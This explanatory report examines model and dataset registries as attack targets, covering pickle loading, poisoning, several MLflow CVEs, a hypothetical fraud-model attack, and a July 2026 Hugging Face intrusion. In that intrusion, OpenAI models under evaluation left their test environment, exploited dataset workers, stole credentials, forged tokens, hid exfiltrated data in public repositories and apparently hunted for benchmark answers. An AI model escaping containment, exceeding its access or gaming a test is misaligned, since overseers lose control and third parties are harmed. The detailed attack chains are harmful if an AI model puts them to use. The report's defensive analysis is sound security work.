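# Dataset and model registries as targets: what an attacker gains by compromising a shared machine learning asset store

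## What registries store, how software loads from them, and why attackers want them

A machine learning registry is a shared store that keeps models or datasets under names and versions and serves them on request. Most programmers who use a model fetch one that somebody else trained, by name, with a line or two of code. They then run it as it is or train it further on their own data. They fetch datasets the same way. An attacker who can change what a registry serves under a name can reach everyone who fetches by that name. An attacker who can only read the registry may still obtain models, data and passwords that their owners meant to keep private.

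Public hubs are registries that accept uploads from anyone. The largest is Hugging Face, run by the company of the same name. When Nvidia's chief executive announced an agreement to buy the company, he reported that the hub had more than 3 million models, 500,000 datasets and 1 million applications, used by more than 18 million people and 200,000 companies (Huang, 2026, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*). A private registry serves one organisation and holds that organisation's models or datasets. Many companies run theirs on MLflow, an open-source program for tracking machine learning work.

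### What is in the store

Each item a registry stores is called an artifact. A model's largest artifact is usually its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A small configuration file records the architecture, such as the number and width of the layers, and names the software class that should rebuild it. If the standard libraries do not include that architecture, the repository also contains ordinary Python code for loading the model. Datasets hold text, images or tables.

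Registries also store metadata about each model. On Hugging Face, according to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), this includes an identifier made of the author's and model's names, the task, the library the model works with, the creation date, tags, and counts of likes and downloads. People choose between similar models partly by those counts, so the metadata influences what they load even though no program executes it.

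A private registry keeps more revealing records. According to MLflow's documentation, its registry links each model version to the run or notebook that produced it, with the data and parameters used, and tags can mark a version as approved for deployment. Anyone who can read these records learns which model the company has in production and how to build a similar one.

Compromising a registry can also expose credentials. An access token is a string that a program uses as a password, and anyone who holds one with write permission can upload under its owner's name. Developers who host applications on a public hub store keys to outside services there. A private registry's server often holds the credentials for the cloud storage where the model files are kept.

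Hugging Face keeps each model in a repository managed by Git, a version control system. A commit is a recorded state of that repository, identified by a hash, which is a short value computed from the contents that changes if they change. MLflow instead numbers the versions registered under each model name consecutively, starting at 1. Each version is a database entry, and you can't tell from the number alone whether the bytes behind it are unchanged. An alias is a named pointer to a version, such as "champion" for the model now serving production, and the registry's users can move it to another version. Pinning means fetching one fixed version or commit instead of whatever a name or alias currently points to.

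### One load call, step by step

Suppose a company's service loads a language model with transformers, Hugging Face's Python library and the most common one on its hub. The programmer's code identifies the model only by its author and name.

The library first resolves the name to a commit, by default the newest one on the repository's main branch. Similarly, in MLflow the address "models:/MyModel/1" leads to version 1, and "models:/MyModel@champion" leads to whichever version has the alias "champion". The user is trusting the registry to keep the name under its rightful owner's control and to resolve it to the right commit or version. If someone changes where the name or alias points, the same line of code loads different files.

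The library then downloads the configuration, the weights and some smaller files and keeps copies on the local disk. On later loads it checks whether the branch has moved and fetches whatever has changed. Encryption protects the files from tampering in transit, but not from a registry that serves altered files. A checksum from the same server does not protect against that either, because an intruder who can replace a file may also be able to replace its checksum.

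The library then parses the files, turning bytes on disk into a model in memory. Parsing some formats only reads data, but parsing others runs a program that the uploader wrote, so the user is trusting every instruction in it.

Last, the model runs, and the user relies on the weights to behave as the model's page describes. The earlier steps don't test this, so a file can arrive intact and parse cleanly even if somebody has tampered with the model it contains.

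### Files that run code when opened

Pickle is Python's built-in way of saving objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and those instructions can call functions with arguments that the file supplies. Opening a model from a stranger's pickle file can therefore run the stranger's code, with all the permissions of the program that opened it, before the model makes any predictions.

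*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) compares how the most widely used frameworks save and load models. It classifies formats by whether they store executable objects or only describe a model as data, and by whether they rebuild a whole model or hold only its weights. The table draws on this comparison.

| Format and setting | What the loader does | Code from the file |
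| --- | --- | --- |
| PyTorch, weights_only off | Rebuilds objects from an ordinary pickle | Runs by design |
| PyTorch, weights_only on | Reads a pickle but accepts only tensors and simple types | Restricted; the user supplies the architecture |
| TensorFlow SavedModel | Restores a computation graph and its weights | Runs by design |
| Keras, safe_mode on | Rebuilds the model from a JSON description | Blocks untrusted embedded Python functions |
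| scikit-learn with pickle or joblib | Rebuilds the saved object | Runs by design |
| scikit-learn with Skops | Rebuilds from JSON and stops at unknown types | Depends on the user's review of those types |
| ONNX | Builds a graph from a fixed list of operations | Restricted to those operations |

A repository can also run code on a user's machine without any pickle file. Where a model needs its own loading code, transformers runs it only if the caller sets the option trust_remote_code. The library then downloads the Python files from the repository and imports them, which executes them. Model pages often include the option in their sample code, and people copy it. The option applies to whichever commit the call resolves to, so a programmer who read the files in March and did not pin the commit may be running different files in June. PyTorch Hub, a loading mechanism built into PyTorch, runs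 repository code as part of ordinary loading. Its load command fetches an entry-point script from a GitHub repository and uses it to build the model.

The safetensors format, which Hugging Face developed, stores weights without the executable instructions that a pickle file can contain. A header lists each block of numbers with its type, shape and position, and the rest of the file is the numbers themselves, so a correct parser has nothing to execute. Python files elsewhere in the repository can still carry malicious code, and the format does not verify that the numbers are the ones the publisher trained.

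Not every format that looks like plain data is equally safe. Digregorio and colleagues examined frameworks that restore complete models and advertise safe loading, and found six previously unknown flaws, some in Keras's safe mode, that each let a crafted file run arbitrary code. Even a JSON description of a whole model has to name the components the loader should build, which an attacker can try to exploit. Safetensors avoids much of this risk because it stores tensors rather than a description of the whole model. Attackers can also bypass safe settings. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) describes a downgrade attack on Keras, in which the attacker supplies a file in an older format that the library still loads in the old, vulnerable way. Even so, the practitioners Digregorio and colleagues surveyed tended to trust names and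 documentation that suggested security.

Even with a perfect parser, the weights themselves can be malicious. Poisoning means altering training data or weights so that the resulting model behaves as the attacker wishes. One simple form is flipping labels, such as marking harmful samples in a training set as harmless. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Smith and Ingram reproduce a well-known demonstration from 2017, in which a model classified road signs normally but mistook a stop sign with a yellow square on it for a speed limit sign. Such a model can be stored in a safetensors file and load without a warning.

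### Why a central store attracts attackers

The most obvious reason to attack a registry is that one artifact can have many downstream users, meaning any person, service or training job that fetches the artifact or a model built from it. On Hugging Face, at most a few thousand of the hub's millions of models account for about half of all downloads, though sources conflict on the exact number. Hugging Face (2026) reported that the 200 most downloaded models, 0.01% of the total, made up 49.6% of all downloads, while about half of all models had fewer than 200 downloads each. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), which used the hub's download logs from June 2020 to August 2025, attributes the same 49.6% share to 2,875 models.

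More recent figures also show a few models taking a large share of downloads. *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* (Friedman, 2026) examined a snapshot of the 3,000 most downloaded models on 9 July 2026 and found that the top ten took 24.8% of the sample's downloads and the top hundred 53.4%. One model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, had 255.4 million downloads. It is a small model that turns sentences into lists of numbers for search, the sort of component that gets built into other software. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the company's mid-year figures, reports that models with under 1 billion parameters took 83% of all-time downloads and that no model released in 2026 had reached the top 25. The models with the widest reach are therefore mostly older, smaller ones that people set up once and stopped thinking about, rather than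 the ones in the news.

Download counts overstate the number of people involved because automated pipelines, bots and repeated pulls inflate them (Lambert and Brand, 2026). 255 million downloads do not mean 255 million machines. But this automated traffic helps an attacker, because test servers, training jobs and services fetch a model whenever they start, without anyone reading the model's page or noticing that a file has changed. The AI Wire reports that coding agents, AI systems that write and run software, are adding to this traffic.

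Smith and Ingram list developers' trust in widely used repositories among the things attackers exploit. People are more likely to try a poisoned model if it appears under a famous laboratory's name than if it comes from an unknown account. Attackers also want credentials, since a token stolen from one registry may give access to the owner's other repositories or cloud accounts.

A less obvious reason to attack a public hub is that it processes what people upload. Digregorio and colleagues describe how Hugging Face scans every file for malware, lists the suspicious modules that pickle files import, searches for leaked credentials, and passes models to scanners from two security companies. It also prepares previews of datasets. Most of this work is meant to protect users, but it requires the hub's own machines to open files from strangers all day, and a flaw in any program that opens them could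 give an uploader access to those machines.

Competition officials are interested in Hugging Face's position for some of the same reasons attackers are. Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy the company for $12.93 billion. In October, Stan's *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (2026) relayed that the US Justice Department was asking whether the deal would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI". Fortune (2026) cited a securities filing that gave the first half of 2027 as the expected closing date. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported on 4 December that the target was unchanged and that the deal still needed regulatory clearance.

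### Breaking into a registry and uploading to one

Uploading a malicious model to Hugging Face is very different from attacking Hugging Face itself, though news reports tend to describe both as attacks on the hub. Anyone with an account can upload a harmful model to a public hub without breaching it, and the hub stores and serves the file like any other. The attacker then controls one new name that nobody has a reason to fetch. Many models never reach 200 downloads, so most such names will stay obscure unless the attacker finds a way to promote them or make them look like something else.

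Compromising the registry means getting access that its operator did not grant. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, mentions that AI agents hacked the platform earlier in the year, in the July 2026 intrusion. Such an intruder could in principle change what users download under existing names, and so reach the people who already use them. Whether a particular intruder can do this depends on how far the access goes. Being able to read a database of private datasets does not let an intruder alter a public model, and reports of a breach often leave the extent of the access unclear at first.

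An attacker can also take over a publisher's account or steal its access token. The registry's servers then work as designed but deliver the attacker's files under a trusted name. The attacker can alter whatever that account can write to, which may be one obscure model or the entire output of a large laboratory.

Uploaders to a private registry are colleagues, or automated jobs that colleagues set up, so an outsider must first get into the company's network or find a server that someone left open to the internet. What the attacker can do next depends largely on permissions inside the registry. MLflow's documentation ties role-based access controls to managed backends such as Databricks, a commercial data platform, so a company that runs the open-source version may not have the same protection.

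Stokel-Walker writes about a separate matter, models that are openly labeled as having had their safety filters removed. Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 of them in July 2026. These models may help people attack third parties, but the people who download them get what the label describes. An attack on downstream users depends on the artifact being something other than what those users think it is.

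### What an attacker can gain

Access to a registry can be worth five different things, and a break-in that yields one of them may yield none of the others.

An attacker can run code on downstream machines if victims load a file that executes on loading. The code then has the same permissions as the program that loaded it, which on a training cluster may include access to the training data and keys to cloud storage. A laptop in a sealed-off test environment gives the attacker far less access. This attack does not work against users who load only safetensors files with trust_remote_code off, unless the parser has a flaw.

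Attackers who tamper with a stored dataset or model can change how the model behaves without running their own code on the victim's machine. Smith and Ingram describe attackers who aim to make a system slower, less accurate or so prone to false alarms that its operators stop relying on it. They add that, for an attacker with access, such tampering is often more practical than the mathematical attacks that fill the academic literature, which search for tiny changes to an input that fool a model. However, the attacker gets no foothold on the victim's machine, and a backdoor is useful only if its trigger eventually reaches the model.

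An attacker who only has read access to a registry can still steal private models and datasets. Model weights may have taken months of expensive training to produce, and a dataset may contain customers' records. Once these are stolen, the owner cannot make them secret again. Theft does not alter the files, so it does not endanger downstream users, who may never hear of it.

A malicious package can steal credentials from the machines that install it. In late 2022 an attacker uploaded a package called torchtriton to PyPI, the public index of Python packages. It had the same name as a component of PyTorch's nightly test builds, and Python's installer chose the public copy over the real one. The malicious package collected usernames, network addresses, files from the user's home directory, and environment variables, which programmers commonly use to store access tokens. PyPI distributes software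 packages rather than models, but the attack exploited lookup by name, which model registries also use. Stolen credentials are useful mainly for getting into other systems, and they lose their value once the owner revokes them.

**Disrupting supply.** An attacker can make loads fail by deleting or corrupting artifacts, if they have permission to do so, or by causing enough alarm that the operator takes the registry offline. Services with copies on disk may keep running for a while, but new machines cannot start, and training jobs that fetch data as they run will stall. This gives the attacker no information or control, and victims usually notice quickly because failed loads produce error messages.

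## The intrusion into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI models under evaluation uploaded a dataset to Hugging Face and used it to break into the company's servers. The models read private data, collected credentials and gained write access to some of the company's source code, but Hugging Face found no sign that they had changed anything users download. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI acknowledged that its models had left their test environment and carried out the intrusion.

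Most of the public information comes from Hugging Face itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) came out on 16 July, three days after the company cut off the intruder and before it knew which models were responsible. A technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), followed on 27 July. Hugging Face has since corrected several points in the timeline, so summaries written in the first few days sometimes differ from the current version.

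### From an uploaded dataset to the internal clusters

Hugging Face runs programs called workers that process uploaded datasets. Each worker runs in a container, an isolated environment that shares a machine with others. A management system called Kubernetes distributes the containers across a cluster of machines called nodes. A program in one container should not be able to control the node it runs on, let alone the rest of the cluster.

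The intruder exploited two flaws in the code that loads a dataset according to its configuration. The first involved HDF5, a scientific file format that lets a file keep part of its data in another file. The intruder's dataset referred to files on the worker's disk, and the worker returned their contents. These included the worker's source code and its environment variables, some of which held secrets and tokens. The loader checked where a dataset's data came from only for remote addresses, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of the technical report.

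The second flaw was a template injection. A template is text with blanks that a program fills in, and some template languages can also evaluate expressions. The worker evaluated template text that the uploader had written, which let the intruder run any Python code inside the container. The disclosure of 16 July described both flaws as ways of running code, but in the later account, which Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes, the first flaw only let the intruder read files.

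Running code in one container gives an intruder limited access, but the way Hugging Face had set up the systems around the worker let this one get much further. On the evening of Saturday 11 July, according to noze, it created a new container with the node's whole file system attached. That gave it full control of the node, and it went on to occupy eleven nodes. A machine rented from a cloud provider can get its own credentials from an internal address called the metadata service. Containers at Hugging Face could also reach that address, so the intruder collected the node's credentials and used them to request others.

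Less than three hours later, the intruder used a stolen credential that belonged to a shared internal service. The service had mistakenly been given administrator rights on several clusters, so the credential gave the intruder administrator access to all of them. The intruder also found a key to the company's private network, which had 181 enrolled devices, and on 12 July it got into the source control system, which holds the company's code.

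Hugging Face cut the intruder's access on 13 July. The investigators recovered 17,613 separate actions over about four and a half days. The intruder spent roughly two and a half of those days inside Hugging Face. Most of the actions failed. In its conclusions, excerpted in skybrian-links.exe.xyz's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the company wrote that a capable human could have found and exploited the same flaws. The company thought the difference was volume, since the intruder tried many more paths than a person would and kept returning to old leads.

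### What the intruder reached

The first disclosure reported access to "a limited set of internal datasets" and to several credentials used by Hugging Face's services. The later account added that the intruder had opened five customer datasets. The datasets' names and files suggest a connection to ExploitGym and CyberGym, two benchmarks that test AI systems on cybersecurity tasks. Hugging Face believes the intruder was looking for the answers to its own test. An earlier version of the timeline stated that the five datasets contained challenge solutions, but the company withdrew that wording on 30 July.

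The intrusion reached more than the five datasets of customer content. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, an analysis from August 2026, lists an internal database, service credentials, production clusters and a small set of source-control repositories. Hugging Face's controls blocked 84 operations against the stores that hold credentials and cluster keys, but the intruder still obtained one stored secret that contained 136 keys. According to Hugging Face, the only customer records the intruder read were operational metadata about search queries sent to the dataset server.

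The intruder moved some of this material out of the company's systems, partly through the hub itself. It hid compressed data in the commits and branches of public datasets, then collected it from outside. HiddenLayer, an AI security company, found two of these public repositories, listed 547 objects in them and retrieved 510. These included the intruder's tools, the output of its commands and stolen files with their contents largely intact. Anyone else who found the repositories while they were public could have copied the same files, so Hugging Face could not assume that only OpenAI's models had accessed them.

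### What "no tampering found" covers

Hugging Face reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (the applications that users host on the hub), and said its container images and published packages were clean. These findings are useful, but each depends on a particular check.

| What Hugging Face examined | What it found | What the finding leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
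| Public models, datasets and Spaces | No evidence of tampering | Whether the intruder had the means to change them |
| Source-control repositories | No unauthorised commits, branches or workflow changes | The intruder held permission to make such changes |
| Container images and packages | Hashes match the expected values | A change made before the build would alter the expected value too |
| The dataset server's database | The intruder read it; no writes from the nodes examined | Activity from any other node |
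| Network traffic records | No bulk extraction from the database | Smaller transfers |

The intruder took over an automated account with permission to write to source-code repositories and to open pull requests, which are proposals to change code. It opened one to see how the company's build system would react. Hugging Face then reviewed the repositories and found nothing altered, which is good news for anyone who installed a package that month. But because the intruder apparently didn't try to change the code, the review is little evidence of whether the company's defences would have stopped such an attempt.

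If Hugging Face is right that the intruder wanted benchmark answers, the intruder had no reason to alter a model. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, quotes Adrien Carreira, one of the engineers behind the timeline, as saying that the intruder made every destructive call to the cloud provider as a dry run, which simulates an action without carrying it out. The absence of damage is therefore partly due to this intruder's aim, and another intruder with the same credentials might have behaved quite differently.

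The hash comparison on packages is stronger evidence, provided the intruder could not edit the record of expected hashes. This is harder to ensure for the millions of models that outsiders upload, because the hub's own database may be the only record of what each file should contain. If publishers signed their files with keys the hub never held, the files could be checked independently.

All of these findings also depend on Hugging Face's own records and on logs that the investigators retrieved from a machine the intruder had used as a base. The investigators counted the actions they "were able to recover" and decoded most, but not all, of the intruder's encrypted messages. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the exposed secrets, and the investigators could read the rest only after they had reproduced the intruder's encryption key.

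Hugging Face brought in outside forensic specialists, but noze noted in its summary that no third party had independently confirmed the account. HiddenLayer's collection provides some outside evidence by showing what the intruder carried out through two repositories, but it can't establish that nothing changed inside Hugging Face's servers.

### What a poisoner could have tried with the same access

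None of these accounts describes an attempt to poison a model or dataset. The possibilities below are inferences from the access that Hugging Face reported, and the details of the intrusion may have ruled some of them out.

The most far-reaching option would have been to change the source code of a library that users install. Whether this was possible depends on which repositories the stolen account could write to and whether changes to them needed approval. A malicious change that reached a release would run on the machines of everyone who upgraded, including people who load only safetensors files and never allow remote code. But it would be fairly conspicuous, because it would stay in the repository's history and many people read the code of popular open-source libraries.

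A poisoner might instead have targeted the models. An administrator of a cluster controls the programs that run on it, so if the programs that resolve names and serve files ran on one of the affected clusters, the poisoner could have made a popular model's name lead to altered weights. Doing this through a new commit would leave a visible record, and users who had pinned an earlier commit would not receive it. Serving different bytes for an existing commit would be harder to notice, but anyone who checked the file against a saved hash would detect the change. Because automated jobs fetch popular models so often, even a few hours might have been enough to reach many machines.

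The intruder first broke into the workers that process datasets for display. Someone in control of those workers could make a dataset's preview show harmless rows when its files contained poisoned ones, without needing administrator rights or access to source control. This could work because many people judge a dataset by its preview. It would not deceive anyone who didn't rely on the preview, and the poisoner would still have to get people to choose that dataset.

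The intruder also stole a key that the company's systems used to sign identity tokens, and used it to issue its own tokens, which the systems accepted as valid. This would have made any of these changes harder to spot, because a change made with such a token could look like routine activity by a legitimate service. Investigators would have to work out from timing and context that it wasn't.

Poisoning would have been worse for downstream users than what happened. Even if Hugging Face shut out the attacker and replaced every stolen key, an altered model would remain on the hub until somebody noticed it. Copies would remain on users' disks even longer, as would any models trained from them.

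### Why opening uploaded files is dangerous for a hub

A hub that processes uploads can't choose whose files its machines open. An attacker can decide what a file contains and when to send it, study the result, and try again. The attacker loses very little from repeated failures, but the hub has to handle every attempt correctly.

Safer file formats help less here than on a user's machine. According to the later account, neither flaw needed a pickle file, and the first did not involve running any code from the dataset. HDF5 files can refer to other files, which is convenient when a large experiment is spread over several disks, but on a shared server this feature let a stranger read the server's secrets. Data formats have many such features, and anyone who builds a service to open files from the public has to consider all of them.

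Software companies already manage this kind of risk in build systems, which compile and test code whenever a programmer submits a change. Build systems obviously run code that may be faulty or hostile, so companies put them on dedicated machines with limited permissions and controlled network access (cloudmagazin, 2026). Data pipelines often lack these protections because people think of them as only processing data.

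With the same precautions, the malicious dataset would probably have given the attacker much less. A worker needs to read one dataset and write one result. If it has no long-lived secrets in its environment and cannot reach the metadata service or the internal network, an intruder who takes it over gets a temporary container with little in it. The summary from noze similarly argues that misconfigured identities and exposed keys did more than flaws in code to make the break-in serious. Hugging Face's priorities after the incident include narrow trust boundaries, short-lived credentials and blocked metadata access.

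The hub could also process fewer uploads, but that would make it less useful to its users. Previews let people inspect a dataset without downloading it, and malware scanners have to open files to check them. If the hub stopped doing this, it would be safer, but the risk of opening unknown files would shift to users, who are usually less equipped to deal with it. Isolating the workers seems better, though it takes engineering effort and the isolation can have flaws.

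### The response

Hugging Face fixed the flaws that had let the intruder in, removed the intruder from the affected clusters and rebuilt the compromised nodes. The company revoked and replaced the credentials it knew were affected, then began replacing others as a precaution. It also tightened the rules on what may run in its clusters and blocked containers from reaching the metadata service. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

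Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring uncovered the intrusion, but several security tools had produced signals earlier and nothing had combined them into an alert of the right severity. Most of the activity took place over a weekend. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week.

The investigators first tried to analyse the logs with commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked much of the work because it involved real attack commands. They switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they could run on their own machines. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from going to another company.

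Hugging Face advised all users, as a precaution, to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts. At the time, it was still working out whether the intrusion had affected customers' data. The review matters because replacing a token does not undo changes that someone has already made with it.

### The 2024 disclosure about Spaces

The company had given similar advice two years before, when Hugging Face's *Space secrets leak disclosure* (2024), dated 31 May, reported unauthorised access to the Spaces platform and a suspicion that someone had read some of the secrets stored there. Security Boulevard's *exploiting file read vulnerabilities in gradio to steal secrets* (2024) explains that these secrets are keys developers store for their hosted applications, which receive them as environment variables.

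That article, whose findings its authors had reported to Hugging Face the previous December, describes flaws in Gradio, a popular tool for building such applications. An attacker could use them to read an application's files and obtain its secrets. Hugging Face's disclosure does not mention those flaws or say how the unauthorised access came about, so there is no good reason to treat them as the cause. In the 2026 intrusion too, a flaw that only allowed file reads was enough to expose the secrets in a program's environment.

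Much less is public about the 2024 incident than about the 2026 intrusion. Hugging Face said it suspected that "a subset" of secrets had been accessed, and ITPro's *Hugging Face issues warning after detecting 'unauthorized access' to its Spaces platform* reported that the number of affected users was unconfirmed. The credentials at risk in 2024 belonged to users, so a thief could have acted as those users on the hub, within each token's permissions, and perhaps on outside services as well. In 2026 the intruder mainly took Hugging Face's own credentials, which gave access to its internal systems.

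In 2024 the company revoked the Hugging Face tokens among the exposed secrets, notified their owners and moved the remaining secrets into a key management service. It also removed tokens that whole organisations had shared, and urged users to switch to fine-grained tokens, which grant access only to chosen repositories and actions. Hugging Face had evidently not applied this advice everywhere in its own systems by July 2026, when a single shared credential with far too many rights gave access to several clusters.

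## Flaws in MLflow that let one user overwrite another's model

The intruder at Hugging Face needed several flaws and stolen credentials before it could write to anything important. But at a company running an older release of MLflow, one ordinary employee's login could be enough to replace a colleague's model. MLflow has more than 60 million downloads a month, according to Arghire's *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft*, though automated installs inflate that figure much as they do on public hubs. In 2026, researchers found several flaws in MLflow, most of which give an attacker something different. Each has a number in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known software flaws.

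### The missing permission check

A company can let its data scientists read and write model files directly in cloud storage, or it can have the MLflow server do this for them. With the second option, called artifact serving, the company doesn't have to give everyone a storage key, but it relies mainly on the server's permission checks to protect each user's files from other users.

In a multipart upload, a large file is sent in pieces that the storage system joins together. In the flaw CVE-2026-2651, the server checked that someone making such an upload had a valid login, but not that they had permission to write to that location. *CVE-2026-2651*, an analysis of the patch by the security company Miggo, traces this to two omissions. The function that determines which requests need a permission check didn't recognise multipart uploads, and the function that selects the check had none for them.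 The server did check permissions for ordinary uploads.

Anyone with a low-privileged account could therefore overwrite files that belonged to other users. The flaw did not let them read those files.

Sources disagree about which release fixed the flaw. Most advisories repeat a description that lists versions up to 3.10.1.dev0 as affected and 3.10.0 as the fix, even though 3.10.1.dev0 is a development build numbered after 3.10.0. The main CVE record, MITRE's *Missing Authorization Validation in mlflow/mlflow* (2026), lists only versions before 3.10.0 as affected. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2220* (2026), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source packages, also lists 3.10.0 and 3.10.1 as affected and gives the test build 3.11.0rc0 as the first fixed version. GitLab's *CVE-2026-2651* (2026) puts the fix one test build later.

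The long list of bug fixes in the 3.11.1 release notes, copied in *pypi mlflow 3.11.1*, omits this fix, which suggests it shipped earlier. But a company has little reason to rely on that inference, since 3.11.1 is safe by every account.

### Why the score is 9.0

Huntr, a bug bounty platform for machine learning software, gave CVE-2026-2651 a score of 9.0 out of 10 (critical) on CVSS, the standard severity scale. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-2651* lists the same score as a preliminary rating, and lists no Red Hat product as shipping an affected version.

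A CVSS score combines answers to eight questions about a flaw. According to the answers in OSV's *CVE-2026-2651* (2026), the attacker works over the network, needs only a low-privileged account and faces no unusual obstacles, but someone else has to act before the harm occurs. The harm extends beyond the flawed component, with a high loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability.

Overwriting a file doesn't reveal secrets, so the high confidentiality rating only makes sense if the score also covers what happens when somebody later loads the file. If the file is a pickle or uses another format that can run code, loading it can run the attacker's code on that person's machine.

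The severity score depends heavily on whether it counts the loading of the overwritten model. Together, the overwriting and the loading score about 6.05 for impact and 2.27 for ease of exploitation. The formula adds the two, multiplies by 1.08 because the harm crosses into another system, and rounds up to 9.0. The score would be 9.9 if nobody else had to act. If we scored only the overwriting, as a high loss of integrity on the MLflow server, the result would be 6.5.

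Under CVSS, the victim's part counts as "user interaction", but a production service that reloads its model at startup can do that part automatically. But if a company loads only formats that cannot run code, the attacker can alter the model but gains no access to the machine, so the score of 9.0 probably overstates the damage.

### What other flaws would add

To use CVE-2026-2651 effectively, an attacker has to know which file to overwrite. Some of the other flaws reveal this, and one makes CVE-2026-2651 unnecessary.

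| Flaw | Access needed | What the attacker gains | What the attacker still lacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CVE-2026-2734 | Any login | A list of every model version, with descriptions, tags and file locations | The files themselves |
| CVE-2026-33866 | Any login | Other users' saved model files | A way to change them |
| CVE-2026-69148 | A login, a model of one's own and the identifier of a private run | Files that the run stored | A way to change them |
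| CVE-2026-2614 | Network access only | Files on the server's own disk | A way to change them or run code |
| CVE-2026-2651 | Any login | The ability to overwrite other users' files | Any effect until someone loads them |
| CVE-2026-2033 | Network access only | Code running on the server | Rights beyond those of the server's account |

The listing flaw affects versions up to 3.9.0 and has a score of 6.5 in GitLab's *CVE-2026-2734* (2026). MLflow had two ways to search model versions, and neither checked the user's permission for each model. According to MLflow's current documentation, *Authentication with Username and Password*, search results leave out models the user isn't allowed to read.

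CVE-2026-33866 scores only 4.3 because the scorer rated the loss of confidentiality as partial. A company whose main asset is its model might well rate it higher. The flaw affects MLflow versions through 3.10.1. GitLab's *CVE-2026-33866* (2026) listed no solution in April, but the release notes for 3.11.1 include the fix.

SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-69148* describes a flaw in MLflow that let a user register a new version of their own model and point it at the files from someone else's private training run. MLflow checked that the files belonged to that run, but not that the user had permission to read it. The user could then open the files through their own model. These might include anything the training job had saved, such as samples of the data. MLflow 3.15.0 fixed the flaw.

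Attackers could exploit the remaining two flaws in the table without logging in. *CVE-2026-2614* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), gives the file-reading flaw a score of 7.5 and lists version 3.10.0 as the fix. Files on a server's disk often contain passwords for other systems.

CVE-2026-2033, which scores 8.1 in INCIBE's *CVE-2026-2033* (2026), let an attacker run code as the MLflow server's account. That account normally has to read and write the model files and the registry's database, so the attacker could probably change both. Most attackers would prefer this flaw to CVE-2026-2651, despite its lower score, because they wouldn't need an account of their own or have to wait for a victim to load anything.

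MLflow has had similar problems before. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mlflow package* lists a flaw from 2024 that let users with permission to edit an experiment delete any artifact, and another that let an attacker create a second model under an existing name. It also lists a default administrator password in a configuration file, which would let an attacker get past the permission checks on any server where nobody had changed it. CrowdSec, a security company, believes MLflow's access controls have not kept up with the growth of its programming interface.

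### A hypothetical attack on a fraud-detection model

Suppose a payments company keeps its fraud-detection model on an MLflow 3.9.0 server that requires a login and has artifact serving enabled. An attacker has stolen the password of a marketing analyst whose account can open only marketing's experiments.

The attacker first uses CVE-2026-2734 to list every model version on the server. The list includes version 14 of a model called "card-fraud", with a tag that marks it as approved for deployment and the location of its files. The attacker then downloads the model through CVE-2026-33866. The copy alone lets the attacker test payments offline and learn which ones the model would let through.

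The attacker uses CVE-2026-2651 to overwrite the model file and change what the company's own service does. The replacement could contain code that runs when the scoring service loads it, giving the attacker that service's permissions and perhaps access to live card transactions. However, security software might detect the service starting other programs or opening new network connections.

The attacker could instead retrain the stolen copy to always rate payments to a few chosen merchants as safe, then use stolen cards at those merchants. Restrictions on pickle files wouldn't prevent this. The model would behave normally on nearly all other payments, and the company might notice only when customers disputed the charges weeks later.

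The overwrite has no immediate effect because the scoring service still has the original model in memory. That night the company restarts the service for a routine update, and it fetches version 14 again, which is now the altered model. If the company instead starts extra copies of the service on a busy afternoon, only those copies get the altered model, and the same payment may receive different scores depending on which copy handles it. A company that builds the model into its software at each release, rather than fetching it at startup, would be safe until the next release.

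### What the registry's records would show

The next morning, the registry's page for the model still shows version 14 with the same creation date, description and training run. The attacker did not need to move the "champion" alias or register a new version, and the version number does not depend on the file's contents. The page may also still show the accuracy the company measured on the original file.

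If the company keeps the server's access logs, they should show upload requests from the marketing analyst's account to a location that belongs to the fraud team. The cloud storage should show a new modification time for the file, and may still have the old copy if the company keeps previous versions. But the storage logs would normally identify the MLflow server as the writer, because the server writes everyone's files when artifact serving is on. An investigator would have to match the times in the two sets of logs to find the account, and then work out who was using it.

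A multipart upload isn't suspicious in itself, because data scientists use it for large models. *CVE-2026-2651*, a page by the security company SentinelOne that is labeled as AI-generated, suggests alerts for uploads by accounts that don't own the files and for model files that change outside scheduled training runs. It also recommends storing a hash of each registered model and checking for changes. This would detect a replaced model unless the attacker could also overwrite the stored hash.

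Upgrading MLflow afterwards would stop further overwriting but wouldn't restore the original file. A company that had run an affected version would also need to check its existing models, which is difficult if it never recorded their hashes.

### Private registries compared with public hubs

A model in a private registry has far fewer downstream users than a popular model on Hugging Face. The fraud model might have only one, the scoring service. A public hub is a much more attractive target for an attacker who wants to infect as many machines as possible.

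But the attacker in the example knows exactly what the model is used to decide and how to profit from changing it. Someone who alters a popular model on a public hub usually doesn't know who will load it or what they will use it for. Many copies may end up in hobby projects or on test machines, and a backdoor for approving card payments would be useless in nearly all of them.

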